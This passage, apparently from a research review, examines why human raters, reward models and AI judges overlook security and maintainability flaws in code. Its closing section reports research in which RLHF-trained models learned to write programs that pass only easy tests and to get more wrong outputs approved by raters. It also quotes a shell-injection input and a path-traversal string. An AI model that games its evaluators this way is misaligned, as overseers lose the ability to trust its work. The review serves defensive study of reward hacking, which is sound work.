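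A short run without failures should therefore reassure people only a little. Suppose someone starts out thinking that an app is equally likely to never fail or to fail 1% of the time. After 20 uses without a failure, they should raise the probability that it never fails from 50% to just 55%.

The effect on votes can be large. Suppose raters try two apps 20 times each. One app never fails, while the other fails 1% of the time but has a nicer layout, which adds one point to its Bradley-Terry score. Under that formula, the 82% of raters who see no failure pick the nicer-looking app 73% of the time. Even if everyone who sees a failure votes against the nicer-looking app, it still gets about 60% of the votes. If raters try each app only three times, which seems more realistic, it gets about 71%.

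This calculation assumes that every use has the same chance of failing, so it often overstates how likely a rater is to see a failure. A rater with only tidy spreadsheets could run the import script a thousand times and never see it crash on a missing date.

Psychologists disagree about whether small samples are the whole explanation. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes Fox and Hadar's objection that sampling error explains the difference between the two groups, but argues that people also give rare events too little weight beyond that. Hertwig and colleagues found one possible reason in their own data. The payoffs from the second half of a student's button presses predicted 75% of final choices, while those from the first half predicted 59%. Students relied more on what they had seen recently, and a rare event is unlikely to be recent.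 If that's right, giving raters more time with an app would help less than it would if small samples were the only problem.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig report in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* that later research also found systematic differences between choices based on described odds and choices based on experience. One of their examples of learning from experience is beta testing software, but most of the experiments are much simpler. Participants usually choose repeatedly between two options and see numbers as feedback (*The Future of Decisions From Experience*, 2023), whereas a rater has to notice that something went wrong.

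### Judging a decision by its result

Even people who know the odds tend to think better of a decision that turned out well. This is called outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. The students' average rating of the decision was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

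Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should affect the ratings. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias. Twenty students is a very small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 online participants and found the effect again (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge knows less than the person who made it. Raters are often in that position because they can't follow all of the code, so it's sensible for them to mark down a page that crashes. But if nobody happens to attack an insecure page, its good record leads raters to trust it more than they should.

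In another experiment, Baron and Hershey told participants what would have happened under the other choice, which people usually don't learn about prevention. In one case, a man took a certain $100 over a 50% chance of $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 18.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost and 12.4 when they learned it would have won. Across all the gambles, the effect of learning the other outcome was about half as large as the effect of money actually won or missed. People do respond to an avoided loss, at least when they hear about it, though here too they were partly rewarding luck.

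### When precautions get too much credit

People don't always undervalue prevention. Baron and Hershey also described a woman with a 5% chance of cancer, whose doctor could order an X-ray that carried some cost and danger. She and the doctor had agreed to treat her immediately only if the probability reached 20%. Even a positive X-ray would have raised it to only about 17%, too low to justify treatment, so the doctor was right to skip the test. When the woman turned out to be healthy, participants rated skipping the test at −1.0 and doing it at 16.8. They may not have worked out the 17%, but they gave credit for a useless precaution.

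Whether people value prevention over correction also depends on the type of error. Rude and Shaddy (2024) asked about mistakes such as an insurer giving a safe-driver discount to the wrong people. Participants thought it was more important to prevent unsafe drivers from getting the discount than to correct this afterwards. When safe drivers missed out, participants thought correcting the mistake was more important than preventing it.

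A written description can also make people worry more about a rare risk. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of parents who read that about one child in 14,000 has seizures after a particular vaccine. A doctor knows the same figure but may worry less, having probably vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure. Similarly, raters might give a rare flaw too much weight if they read a warning about it, and no weight if they only try the program.

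Vivid events have a similar effect, but it can fade quickly. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the large investments in airport security after the September 11 attacks may have been excessive. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top priority. The two questions differed slightly, but that probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

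For raters, the equivalent of airport security might be a login page with a padlock icon and a long list of password rules. Those visible features could win votes that a parameterized query never would, even if the page with the padlock is the one an attacker can break into.

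## Experiments with people who judge code

Studies of programmers are closer to preference feedback than studies of voters or gambles. Researchers can test whether people notice a known flaw in a program, and whether programmers consider security when nobody has mentioned it.

### Looking for flaws on request

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people can detect insecure code, and their developers usually saw no difference between secure and vulnerable programs. Eighteen software developers compared pairs of short Python programs written for the same request, and the majority verdict of three developers decided each comparison. Two-thirds had computer science degrees, 95% had more than two years of programming experience, and 43% rated their own Python as advanced, so they probably knew more about code than many people who vote on public websites.

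Each pair had a right answer that didn't depend on anyone's taste. For correctness, one program was a human-written solution and the other was an AI-written one that had failed a test. For efficiency, Liu and colleagues counted the instructions the processor executed. For security, they relied on the static analyser and had the language model GPT-4o write the repaired versions. GPT-4o also wrote neutral requests, because some of the original ones favoured the vulnerable version. One specified SHA-1, an outdated way of fingerprinting data, so a program that used a safer method would have seemed to ignore the request.

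| | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 660 | 352 | 207 |
| Accuracy, counting a tie as half right | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
| Pairs with no winner | 19% | 11% | 74% |
| Accuracy when the developers named a winner | 93% | 78% | 87% |
| Verdicts given with "very high" confidence | 31.8% | 11.3% | 19.2% |

The low score for security comes mostly from the 73.9% of pairs that ended in a tie. Because a tie counts as half right, they contribute about 37 of the 59.7 points. The developers' accuracy on the remaining pairs was

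$$\frac{59.7 - 73.9/2}{100 - 73.9} \approx 0.87$$

On security, the developers called 153 of the 207 pairs ties, answered 47 correctly and got 7 wrong. If they had preferred insecure code, perhaps because it was shorter, there would be many more wrong answers. On efficiency, they named a winner in nearly nine out of ten pairs but got more than a fifth of those wrong. Wrong votes on efficiency train a reward model to prefer slow code, whereas ties on security don't train it either way.

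In one of the seven wrong answers, both programs look up a running process by a number the user types. The insecure version hands the whole command to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, so an attacker who enters `$(rm -rf *)` instead of a number can delete files. This is much the same mistake as SQL injection. The secure version treats the input as plain text. All three developers preferred the insecure version.

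Some of the ties may be reasonable, because whether an attacker could exploit a flaw often depends on the rest of the software, which a short program doesn't show. But several AI judges picked the repaired version in more than 95% of the same pairs, so the difference was at least detectable.

The developers also didn't realise how much they were missing. None of them reported low confidence for any of the three qualities, so a company that threw out low-confidence votes would have kept all of theirs. They took their time, spending an average of 7.8 minutes on each pair and about 9 minutes when judging efficiency or security. Their notes suggest that the difference arose partly because they could test correctness by hand but needed specialist knowledge to judge the other two.

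The developers also made mistakes when judging correctness. In one task, the program was supposed to count only lower-case letters, and all three developers overlooked this. In another, they couldn't tell two versions apart, although one failed only when the input was zero. The failure on zero is a robustness problem, so the 84.9% for correctness probably overstates how well these developers would judge robustness.

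For a rough calculation, suppose people rating login pages notice security flaws as often as these developers did, and always vote for the more secure page when they see a difference. In the other 73.9% of comparisons, they judge by layout, and the insecure page's one-point lead there wins it 73% of the votes. The insecure page then wins about 54% of all votes, even though every rater puts security first.

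In ordinary preference feedback, nobody tells raters to look for security, and they may not put it first. Liu and colleagues' developers knew that security was the question, so these results don't measure how much weight they would have given it otherwise. The team also judged pairs of programs for 309 other tasks by choosing the one they would use, and only 145 of those pairs had no conflicting choices. But Liu and colleagues didn't establish which programs in those pairs were more secure, so the choices don't show how much weight the team gave security either.

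### When nobody mentions security

The best evidence on what programmers do unprompted comes from people writing code. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students a working day to add registration and login to an unfinished social network. They told half the students that the study was about storing passwords securely and asked them to do so. They told the other half that it was about how easy certain programming tools are to use.

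Password storage is a good test because people who use a site can't see how it's done. A careless site stores each password as plain text, while a careful one adds random characters, runs the result through a function that is very hard to reverse, and stores only the output and the random characters. The difference appears only when someone steals the database, because the thief can read plain-text passwords immediately but has to guess the protected ones one by one.

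The students who weren't asked for secure storage stored the passwords in plain text. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), a later paper on the same problem, summarises the results slightly differently, with 10% of the students who weren't asked attempting a secure solution, compared with 70% of those who were. In both accounts, asking made a large difference, though 20 students is a small sample.

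Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. Naiakshina and colleagues found that some students with a good understanding of security didn't apply it to the task, while others who knew very little produced secure code. Half of the students had a toolkit with ready-made functions for storing passwords safely, but they had to think of using them. Even most students who were asked for security got the login working first and added protection afterwards. Some of those who tried used outdated methods.

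This doesn't quite fit either of the claims about raters. The students who knew how to protect a password could have detected the problem, but security mostly didn't occur to them, so they hadn't weighed it against something else and rejected it. When the researchers asked afterwards, the students said they would have stored the passwords securely in a commercial product. Naiakshina and colleagues checked this with a further study of freelance developers, and *Do this! Do that!* reports that the freelancers didn't think of security without a prompt either.

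A paid rater could make the same excuse as the students, because the rater knows that the login page being judged will never have real customers. But the rater's vote helps train a reward model, which then helps train a model whose pages do go live. Developers could reduce this problem by telling raters to imagine having to run the site themselves.

Raters might do better than the students, because noticing a plain-text password in finished code is probably easier than remembering to protect one. This is a guess, since none of these studies asked people to choose between two finished programs. The effect of the request suggests that asking raters about security would at least make more of them check for it. However, the developers in Liu and colleagues' study missed most of the flaws even though they were asked about security.

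### Trusting code that works

People may also take working code as a sign of secure code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues randomly assigned 33 participants to work with an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. Most were students. The assistant ran on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and both groups could search the internet. The researchers told everyone that the tasks were related to security, so the study doesn't test what people do unprompted.

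The group with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. When asked to sign a message so that recipients could verify who sent it, 3% of them wrote a secure solution, compared with 21% of the group without the assistant. When asked to add a record to a database, where the danger is SQL injection, 36% of the group with the assistant and 50% of the group without it wrote a secure solution. There was no clear difference on the fifth task, which was in C.

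Across all tasks, after adjusting for participants' backgrounds, access to the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer. The evidence is only moderately strong. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 5.6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The participants' opinions of their own work are more relevant to raters. On every task, the group with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group did. Within the assistant group, people with insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those with secure answers did. One task was to write a function that opens files only inside a certain folder. Participants who got this wrong gave the assistant an average of 4.0 out of 5 for its ability to write secure code, while those who got it right gave it 1.5.

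In that task, the assistant's code often checked only that the file's address began with the folder's name. An address such as `/safedir/../secrets` passes this check, but the two dots lead back out of the folder. A user who tests the function with an ordinary file inside the folder and another outside it will see it behave correctly both times. On the signing task, one participant fixed an error message, wrote tests to check that the code worked, and submitted it when they passed. The tests covered only what the code was visibly supposed to do, so they missed that it was still insecure.

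Codex is now several generations old, so these rates of insecure code are out of date. The results on trust may hold for longer because they concern people, although trust in a better model would be mistaken less often. Later experiments have mostly measured speed. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reviews them and finds the evidence on code quality less clear. In one experiment, at ANZ Bank, programmers who used the assistant GitHub Copilot finished faster and produced fewer bugs.

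Confident wording can have a similar effect to working code. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes an experiment in which people marked errors in AI-written answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertiveness distorted their judgements of the errors, and they preferred the more assertive answers. Their overall preferences reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The paper also offers preliminary evidence that RLHF makes a model's answers disproportionately more assertive.

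This is some of the more direct evidence on weighting, because it compares people's overall preferences with separate judgements about particular errors, but it concerns ordinary answers rather than programs. Code usually comes with comments and an explanation, so a model that describes its login page as "following security best practices" might win votes whether or not the description is true. Liu and colleagues removed comments from their programs partly because comments can make faulty code "sound right", but raters in ordinary preference feedback still see them.

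### Running the code before voting

*BigCodeArena* lets voters click through the running programs or edit the code before choosing, because many people judge code badly when they can only read it. The site shows the two results only when both are ready, so a model that takes longer to check its own work doesn't lose votes for being slow.

It is unclear how much running the code improves people's votes, because *BigCodeArena* didn't have people judge the same pairs both with and without running the code. It made that comparison only for AI judges, most of which agreed with the human votes more often when they saw the results.

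To check the votes, two programmers with more than five years of experience judged 470 of the comparisons again. They ran all the code and had up to ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original vote 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, while the two agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. The ordinary voters thus agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. This doesn't show that the votes were accurate, because the voter and both experts may all choose an insecure login page if it looks nicer than a secure one.

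The disagreements often arose when both programs ran successfully but differed in how they handled input or error messages, which is partly a matter of robustness. Whether a voter sees such a difference depends on what they type, and most don't type much. In *BigCodeArena*'s records, 72% of the sessions in which people tried out an app lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. In apps built with React, a popular web toolkit, the average session had 12 key presses and about six clicks, too few to expose most rare failures.

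People who judge code without leaving their own work take even less time. *Copilot Arena* collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, and the median vote came seven seconds after the two suggestions appeared. The paper interprets this as a sign that users considered both suggestions instead of accepting one immediately. Seven seconds may be enough to see which suggestion fits the surrounding code, but the developers in Liu and colleagues' study spent more than 70 times as long on security and usually saw no difference. This comparison is rough because their programs may have been longer than a typical suggestion.

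Voters can see little of a program's security or maintainability even when they can run it. Voters on *BigCodeArena* could judge several qualities separately, including efficiency and maintainability, but these verdicts were optional, and the paper doesn't list security among the qualities. Running the code may even make appearance count for more, because someone who can click through a finished page has less reason to read its code. One conversation in the paper illustrates what a user notices once a program runs. The user asked for an event planner, checked that the form could create an event, and then complained that the design was boring and asked for more emojis and brighter colours.

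### Whether experts would vote differently

If general programmers miss security flaws, hiring raters who know more about security might help, but the evidence is mixed. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, never having taken a security class lowered the odds of a secure answer by about as much as using the assistant did. On the database task, participants without security experience also copied 25% of the assistant's suggestions, while those with experience copied about 7%.

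In an experiment by Acar and colleagues with active users of the code-sharing site GitHub, cited by Naiakshina and colleagues, neither being a professional developer nor having a security background was associated with writing more secure code. The experts who checked the votes on *BigCodeArena* had years of programming experience, but the paper doesn't describe them as security specialists, and they judged which program was better overall.

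The most useful comparison would give the same pairs to security specialists and general raters, but none of the experiments did this. Liu and colleagues tested only general programmers. If the specialists judged the pairs without being prompted to consider security, their votes would also help to show whether raters miss security flaws or notice them but give them little weight.

Cost is another obstacle. Liu and colleagues estimate that three verdicts on one pair cost about $6.10 even at California's minimum wage, and security specialists earn far more. Developers might still afford specialists for a small share of the comparisons, such as those involving passwords or payments.

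### Measuring maintainability by its effect

Raters can only predict maintainability, but Borg and colleagues measured it more directly by having other developers change the code. In the first phase of their experiment, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. About 95% of participants across both phases were professionals.

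Borg and colleagues found no significant difference between AI-assisted and unassisted code in how long the second group of developers took to extend it, or in the quality of the code they ended up with. If AI-assisted code were much harder to maintain, extending it should have taken longer. They measured quality partly with an automatic score that counts features known to make code confusing, such as deeply nested conditions. The later code may have been slightly better if the original author habitually used AI. In the first phase, developers who used an assistant finished about 31% faster at the median.

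This is evidence against a large hidden drawback, but Borg and colleagues could easily have missed a smaller one. They had planned for 128 developers in the second phase and got 75. That gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how much developers vary). The chance was 57% for a difference of half a standard deviation and 17% for a fifth. The times were also imprecise, because nearly half of the participants in the two phases took breaks or spread the work over several sessions, and Borg and colleagues had to rely on estimates from many of them.

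The design has limits that a bigger sample wouldn't remove. Adding one feature tests only the parts of a program that the feature touches. If the shop's software repeats its tax rate in fourteen places, a developer who adds a search box won't discover this. The experiment also dates from late 2024, before agents that write whole programs became common. Every solution came from a developer who could tidy up the assistant's suggestions before submitting them, which people who can't program don't do with an app builder's code.

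The result bears only indirectly on preference feedback, because Borg and colleagues compared code written with and without an assistant, not code from a model before and after it was trained on people's votes. Even if raters gave maintainability no weight, the assistant's code might still be easy to extend, either because the model had learned good practices from human-written code or because tidy code also tends to work.

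Borg and colleagues also cite a study with contrasting results. He et al. (2026) followed 806 GitHub projects and estimated what changed after their developers adopted the AI code editor Cursor. The projects grew much faster at first, but their code became more complex and produced substantially more static-analysis warnings. The researchers conclude that the early gains in speed tend to give way to a growing maintenance burden. Warnings and complexity measure maintainability only indirectly, whereas Borg and colleagues observed people modifying code. But their experiment covered a single change to a small application, and problems like the fourteen copies of a tax rate may take many changes to build up.

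## Tests of reward models and AI judges on security and maintainability

Programmers often can't tell which of two programs is more secure, but they make only some of the judgements that AI developers use in training. Reward models score a model's outputs during RLHF, and AI judges make most of the comparisons in the popular open preference datasets. Both are built on language models whose training text probably includes many explanations of SQL injection, so they might detect flaws that a human rater would miss.

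### Ranking real code changes

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested more than 40 existing reward models on Themis-CodeRewardBench, a set of 8,866 pairs of programs in eight programming languages. In each pair, one program is better on one of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, or security. The reward model scores the two programs separately and gets the pair right if the better one scores higher, so guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

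Most of the security and maintainability pairs come from real projects on GitHub. A project's history keeps the code from before and after each saved change, called a commit, so a commit that fixes a vulnerability yields a pair. Paul and colleagues selected commits that changed a single file and that the project had accepted and never undone. Several language models then checked that each commit had one clear purpose, such as improving security, and a language model wrote a request that either version could plausibly answer.

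The table gives the percentage of pairs that four reward models ranked correctly, first for all pairs and then for the pairs from commits. Nemotron and Athene are general-purpose reward models, AceCodeRM specialises in code, and Paul and colleagues trained Themis-RM themselves.

| Reward model | Correctness | Maintain-ability | Security | Correctness (commits) | Maintain-ability (commits) | Security (commits) |
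|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7 | 46.4 | 49.6 | 43.2 | 47.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8 | 65.8 | 73.3 | 75.8 | 67.2 | 75.4 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 75.5 | 78.3 | 79.9 | 77.5 | 77.4 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 87.6 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

Across all pairs, the three existing models judge correctness much better than maintainability or security. But more than 80% of the correctness pairs come from sources other than commits, mainly programming contests, whose short, self-contained problems seem easier for reward models to judge. On commits alone, Nemotron ranks bug fixes and security fixes about equally well. AceCodeRM does no better than guessing on any kind of commit, so it struggles with ordinary project code in general, not security in particular.

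The existing models therefore don't have a large weakness specific to security. They are still unreliable, since Nemotron gives the vulnerable version the higher score in about a quarter of the security pairs. It is less accurate on maintainability, even on commits.

### Changing the training data

Themis-RM's higher scores seem to come mostly from its training data. Paul and colleagues trained ordinary Qwen3 language models first on about 110,000 general preference pairs, then on more than 350,000 pairs of programs covering all five criteria. About 127,000 of the program pairs came from commits, and about 38,000 were artificial repairs of vulnerable code. The training commits were older than the test commits and came from different projects, so the models couldn't simply memorise the answers.

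Neither the training method nor model size explains the result. The method was the usual Bradley-Terry loss with two small additions. The smallest Themis-RM has only 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but it ranked 87.7% of the security pairs correctly, more than Nemotron and Athene, which are over a hundred times larger.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Paul and colleagues kept the 8-billion-parameter model and the method the same and changed the data:

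| Pairs used for training | Correctness | Maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five criteria | 91.8 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Correctness only | 90.3 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| Maintainability only | 76.6 | 71.1 | 67.7 |
| Security only | 78.7 | 58.8 | 87.3 |

When trained only on pairs about correctness, the model was almost as accurate on correctness as with the full set, but its accuracy fell by about 18 points on security and 24 on maintainability. The full set is also larger, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the model could clearly learn to recognise secure code from pairs about security. Votes from raters who overlook security would probably be closer to the correctness-only data than to the full set.

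Even the correctness-only model did much better than chance on security. Paul and colleagues explain that improvements in qualities like security often come with changes in what the code does. For example, making a shop's code reject orders for a negative number of items fixes a bug and also stops customers from paying themselves. Training on security didn't make the model worse at judging correctness, since the model trained on everything scored highest on all three qualities.

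Themis-RM can also take an instruction that names the criterion, which could give it an unfair advantage. A version that Paul and colleagues trained without these instructions still ranked 91.9% of the security pairs correctly.

### What a commit can prove

A commit shows that a programmer thought the new version was better and that the project accepted it, but not that anyone could have attacked the old version or that the new one was easier to work with a year later. The language models that filtered the commits may have made mistakes too. Because Themis-RM was trained on commits selected in the same way, some of its success may come from having learned which kinds of commits the filter selects.

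Themis-RM-32B did barely better than chance on maintainability fixes confirmed by CodeQL, a static analyser. It correctly ranked 76 of the benchmark's 128 such pairs, or 59.4%, compared with 90.2% of the maintainability commits. Random guessing on 128 pairs would score between about 41% and 59% most of the time. Nemotron scored 50.8% and Athene 53.9%.

Paul and colleagues describe the maintainability commits as improvements in code style, and Themis-RM's instructions for this criterion mention clear names, consistent formatting, comments and dividing code into modules. The model may therefore have scored highly mainly because it recognises tidy code. A shop's software could be tidily formatted and well commented and still repeat the tax rate in fourteen places.

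The security scores have better support. Paul and colleagues included 173 of the analyser-checked security pairs from Liu and colleagues, and Themis-RM-32B ranked 96.0% of those correctly.

### Asking AI judges about security

Liu and colleagues gave their 207 security pairs to AI judges as well as to programmers, and told the judges to choose the more secure version. Five models from 2024 scored above 97%, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98.1% and Mistral Large 2 with 99.5%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 71.3%, because it often called the two versions equally insecure. The scoring implies that when it chose one, it was right about 97% of the time.

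The same judges did much worse on correctness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct program in 65.8% of pairs, and the best judge did so in 68.9%. Programmers, by contrast, did best on correctness and worst on security. A likely reason is that many security flaws follow a familiar pattern, such as a command built from user input, which a language model can recognise without running the code. To find an ordinary bug, the model may have to work out what the program does with an unusual input, whereas a programmer can run the program with that input.

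These scores show that AI judges can detect flaws when told to look for them, but not that they take security into account without being told to. The side experiment in which Liu and colleagues varied the criterion in the prompt comes closer to testing this. It used two smaller judges trained on about 62,000 artificial pairs of programs, and the drop in their security scores can be compared with their correctness scores.

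| Judge and quality | Quality named | General criterion | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, correctness | 63.0 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| Mistral Nemo, security | 95.2 | 92.3 | 82.6 |
| Mistral-7B, correctness | 59.5 | 58.2 | 55.0 |
| Mistral-7B, security | 91.8 | 91.8 | 73.9 |

When the criterion was left blank, one judge's accuracy on correctness rose slightly and the other's fell by less than 5 points, so the loss was mostly on security. This fits the idea that a judge without instructions pays less attention to security, though accuracy on correctness also had less room to fall because it was already fairly close to 50%. Developers may be able to avoid much of the problem by adding even a general criterion to the prompt.

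### Different scores on the same pairs

The gap between these AI judges and the existing reward models is surprisingly large, possibly because Liu and colleagues' pairs are easier. The pairs consist of short Python programs with faults that an analyser can find, whereas a real security fix may depend on code elsewhere in the project.

But the reward models don't score consistently higher on these pairs. On the 173 pairs that Paul and colleagues reused, Athene scored 80.9%, AceCodeRM 52.0% and Nemotron 60.1%, well below its 75.4% on real security fixes. So the choice of pairs can't explain most of the gap.

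The AI judges had two other advantages. Their prompt named security, and they saw both versions together, so they could compare them line by line. Most reward models score one program at a time, often without input specifying which quality matters. The judges were also different models with different training. Neither paper varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear which matters most.

Seeing both versions probably helps a lot. Paul and colleagues also tested reward models that write out their scores as text. Some got fewer than a third of the security pairs right, which the researchers blame on the coarse scores. If a model gives both login pages 4 out of 5, it hasn't ranked the secure one higher, even if it would have chosen that page in a direct comparison. This could matter in training whenever an AI judge grades outputs individually.

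There is little comparable evidence on the newest AI judges. Models from 2024 had already nearly reached the maximum score on Liu and colleagues' security pairs, so better models can hardly score higher. Maintainability needs new tests most. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of research on AI judges of code, recommends that expert programmers label more examples for qualities such as readability and maintainability. It also finds little research on these judges' biases.

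### Judging the description instead of the code

In a later audit, *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested some of those biases on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They left the answers unchanged and added a note about them to the judge's instructions. One note described the first answer as confident in tone and the second as hesitant. Others described the first answer as a refined draft, or as long and detailed. They could make each note favour either the correct or the incorrect answer by swapping the order of the pair.

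The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialised in code, chose the correct program in the code-writing task.

| Description of the first answer | Correct answer first | Correct answer second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 44.3 |
| Confident | 92.6 | 8.4 |
| Refined | 86.9 | 16.8 |
| Long and detailed | 30.4 | 72.1 |

When the note called the first answer confident, the judge chose that answer about 92% of the time, whether it was correct or not, so the code had almost no influence on the verdict. But the note about length made the judge favour the other answer. AI judges often prefer longer answers, so telling a judge that an answer is long may affect its choice differently from showing it a long answer.

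Qwen3-4B, a general model of similar size, was less affected. Calling the first answer "refined" raised its accuracy from 67.5% to 76.7% when that answer was correct and lowered it from 75.4% to 65.5% when it was wrong. But Zhao and colleagues report that a general Qwen model gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time, so these figures may leave out many pairs.

The paper also gives results for an unnamed GPT model, but they probably contain an error. The change in GPT's overall accuracy matches Qwen3-4B's to the hundredth of a percentage point for all 11 notes on all three tasks. Two models would almost never produce 33 identical changes, so the GPT figures shouldn't count as evidence that larger judges have the same biases.

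The audit tested correctness, and the experimenters wrote its notes, not the models that wrote the code. But a model's own description of its code might sway an AI judge or a human rater in the same way. Comments in the code may have a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues left comments in for both training and testing, Mistral-7B's accuracy on security fell from 91.8% to 79.2%, though Mistral Nemo's hardly changed.

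### Choosing among many programs

Training with a reward model that ranks every security pair correctly might still do little to make code more secure. The test checks which version scores higher, but not by how much. Suppose a reward model gives a login page 0.1 points for being secure and 1 point for a nicer layout. It will score the secure page higher whenever the layouts are equally good, so it could get 100% on security. But it will also score an insecure page with a nicer layout above a secure one. Measuring how much weight a reward model gives to security would require pairs in which the secure version is visibly worse in some way, and neither benchmark was designed to provide these.

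Pair accuracy can be misleading even for correctness. Paul and colleagues had reward models rank 40 solutions per contest problem, then measured how well each model's top ten captured the fully correct ones. Nemotron and Athene had almost the same accuracy on correctness pairs, but Nemotron scored between 72% and 79% on this test, depending on the programming language, and Athene only between 25% and 29%. Themis-RM-32B scored at least 97% in every language. Paul and colleagues didn't run this test for security or maintainability.

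*SecCodePRM* (2026) used a reward model trained on code security to pick from 20 candidate programs for each task. The selected programs were more often correct, and more often both correct and secure, than programs selected by the probability the language model assigned them. Using a reward model this way doesn't require changing the language model. In RLHF, however, the language model keeps adapting to the reward model, and may learn to exploit scoring errors that never appeared among 20 ordinary candidates.

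### Insecure code before any feedback

A language model may already favour insecure code before preference training. Under the RLHF formula, answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so this tendency would survive training on ratings that ignore security. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that models can identify vulnerabilities in code they wrote, but seem to prioritise functionality over security when writing it.

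In *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*, Melo, Reis and colleagues tested six open models that had been trained to predict code but had received no preference training. For 2,422 real vulnerabilities, they compared the probability each model assigned to the code before and after the fix. They report a bias towards insecure code in about 92% of cases.

For this figure, Melo and colleagues counted a case as biased if any one of three measures favoured the vulnerable version. The vulnerable version had the higher total probability in about 85% of cases. But in about 75% of cases, the secure version had the higher average probability per token, the short chunk of text that a model predicts at each step.

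Length can produce this contradiction. The logarithm of a program's total probability is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Each token's log probability is zero or negative, so extra tokens usually lower the total. Suppose a vulnerable piece of code has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/3. The total is about −110. If the fixed version has 171 tokens, each with a probability of 2/5, the total is about −157, even though each token is easier to predict. In the study, the fixed versions were longer by 71 to 136 tokens on average, depending on the model.

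Melo and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain their result, because the difference in length barely correlated with which version a model favoured. That check isn't very convincing. If nearly all the fixes are longer, most could lose because they are longer, even if the exact number of extra tokens makes little difference.

One of the examples avoids the problem of unequal length. In NumPy, a fix moved a safety check so that it ran before the code it was meant to protect. The two versions contain the same statements in a different order, but the model DeepSeek-Coder gave the vulnerable version about 135 times the probability of the fixed one. A set of equal-length pairs would be a better test of the general claim than this single case.

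A model can also write a secure login page in many ways, so the probability of one exact fix doesn't show how often it would write secure code. These six models have at most 13 billion parameters and are much older than current coding models. The study makes it plausible that some insecure habits come from the original training text.

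## What happens when a model is trained to win approval

The models that Melo and colleagues tested had received no preference training, so their insecure habits must have come from somewhere else. To find out what training for approval adds, researchers have to compare the same model before and after that training. One team did this in 2024 with people as judges, and Cursor and OpenAI have described what happened when they trained products on their users' reactions. None of the three measured security, but the 2024 experiment measured how often people missed faults in programs.

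### Programs that pass the easy tests

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model wrote programs for contest problems. Each problem had about 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. In the other, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice.

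For the programming task, they first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on reference solutions. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, their raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated input such as very large numbers. The substitute therefore gave a program 1 point if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

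Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had 10 minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. Another 35 people judged answers to questions about a story, with 3 minutes per answer and the story in front of them. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, once with a general reward model fitted to votes from a public website and once with one fitted to judgements of similar answers.

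| | Programs | Answers, general reward model | Answers, task-specific reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 14.3 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| Raters' error rate before training | 31.3% | 40.8% | 42.9% |
| Raters' error rate after training | 45.7% | 48.2% | 58.5% |
| Wrong outputs approved before training | 29.6% | 46.7% | 41.0% |
| Wrong outputs approved after training | 47.9% | 70.2% | 65.1% |

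Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two rows cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

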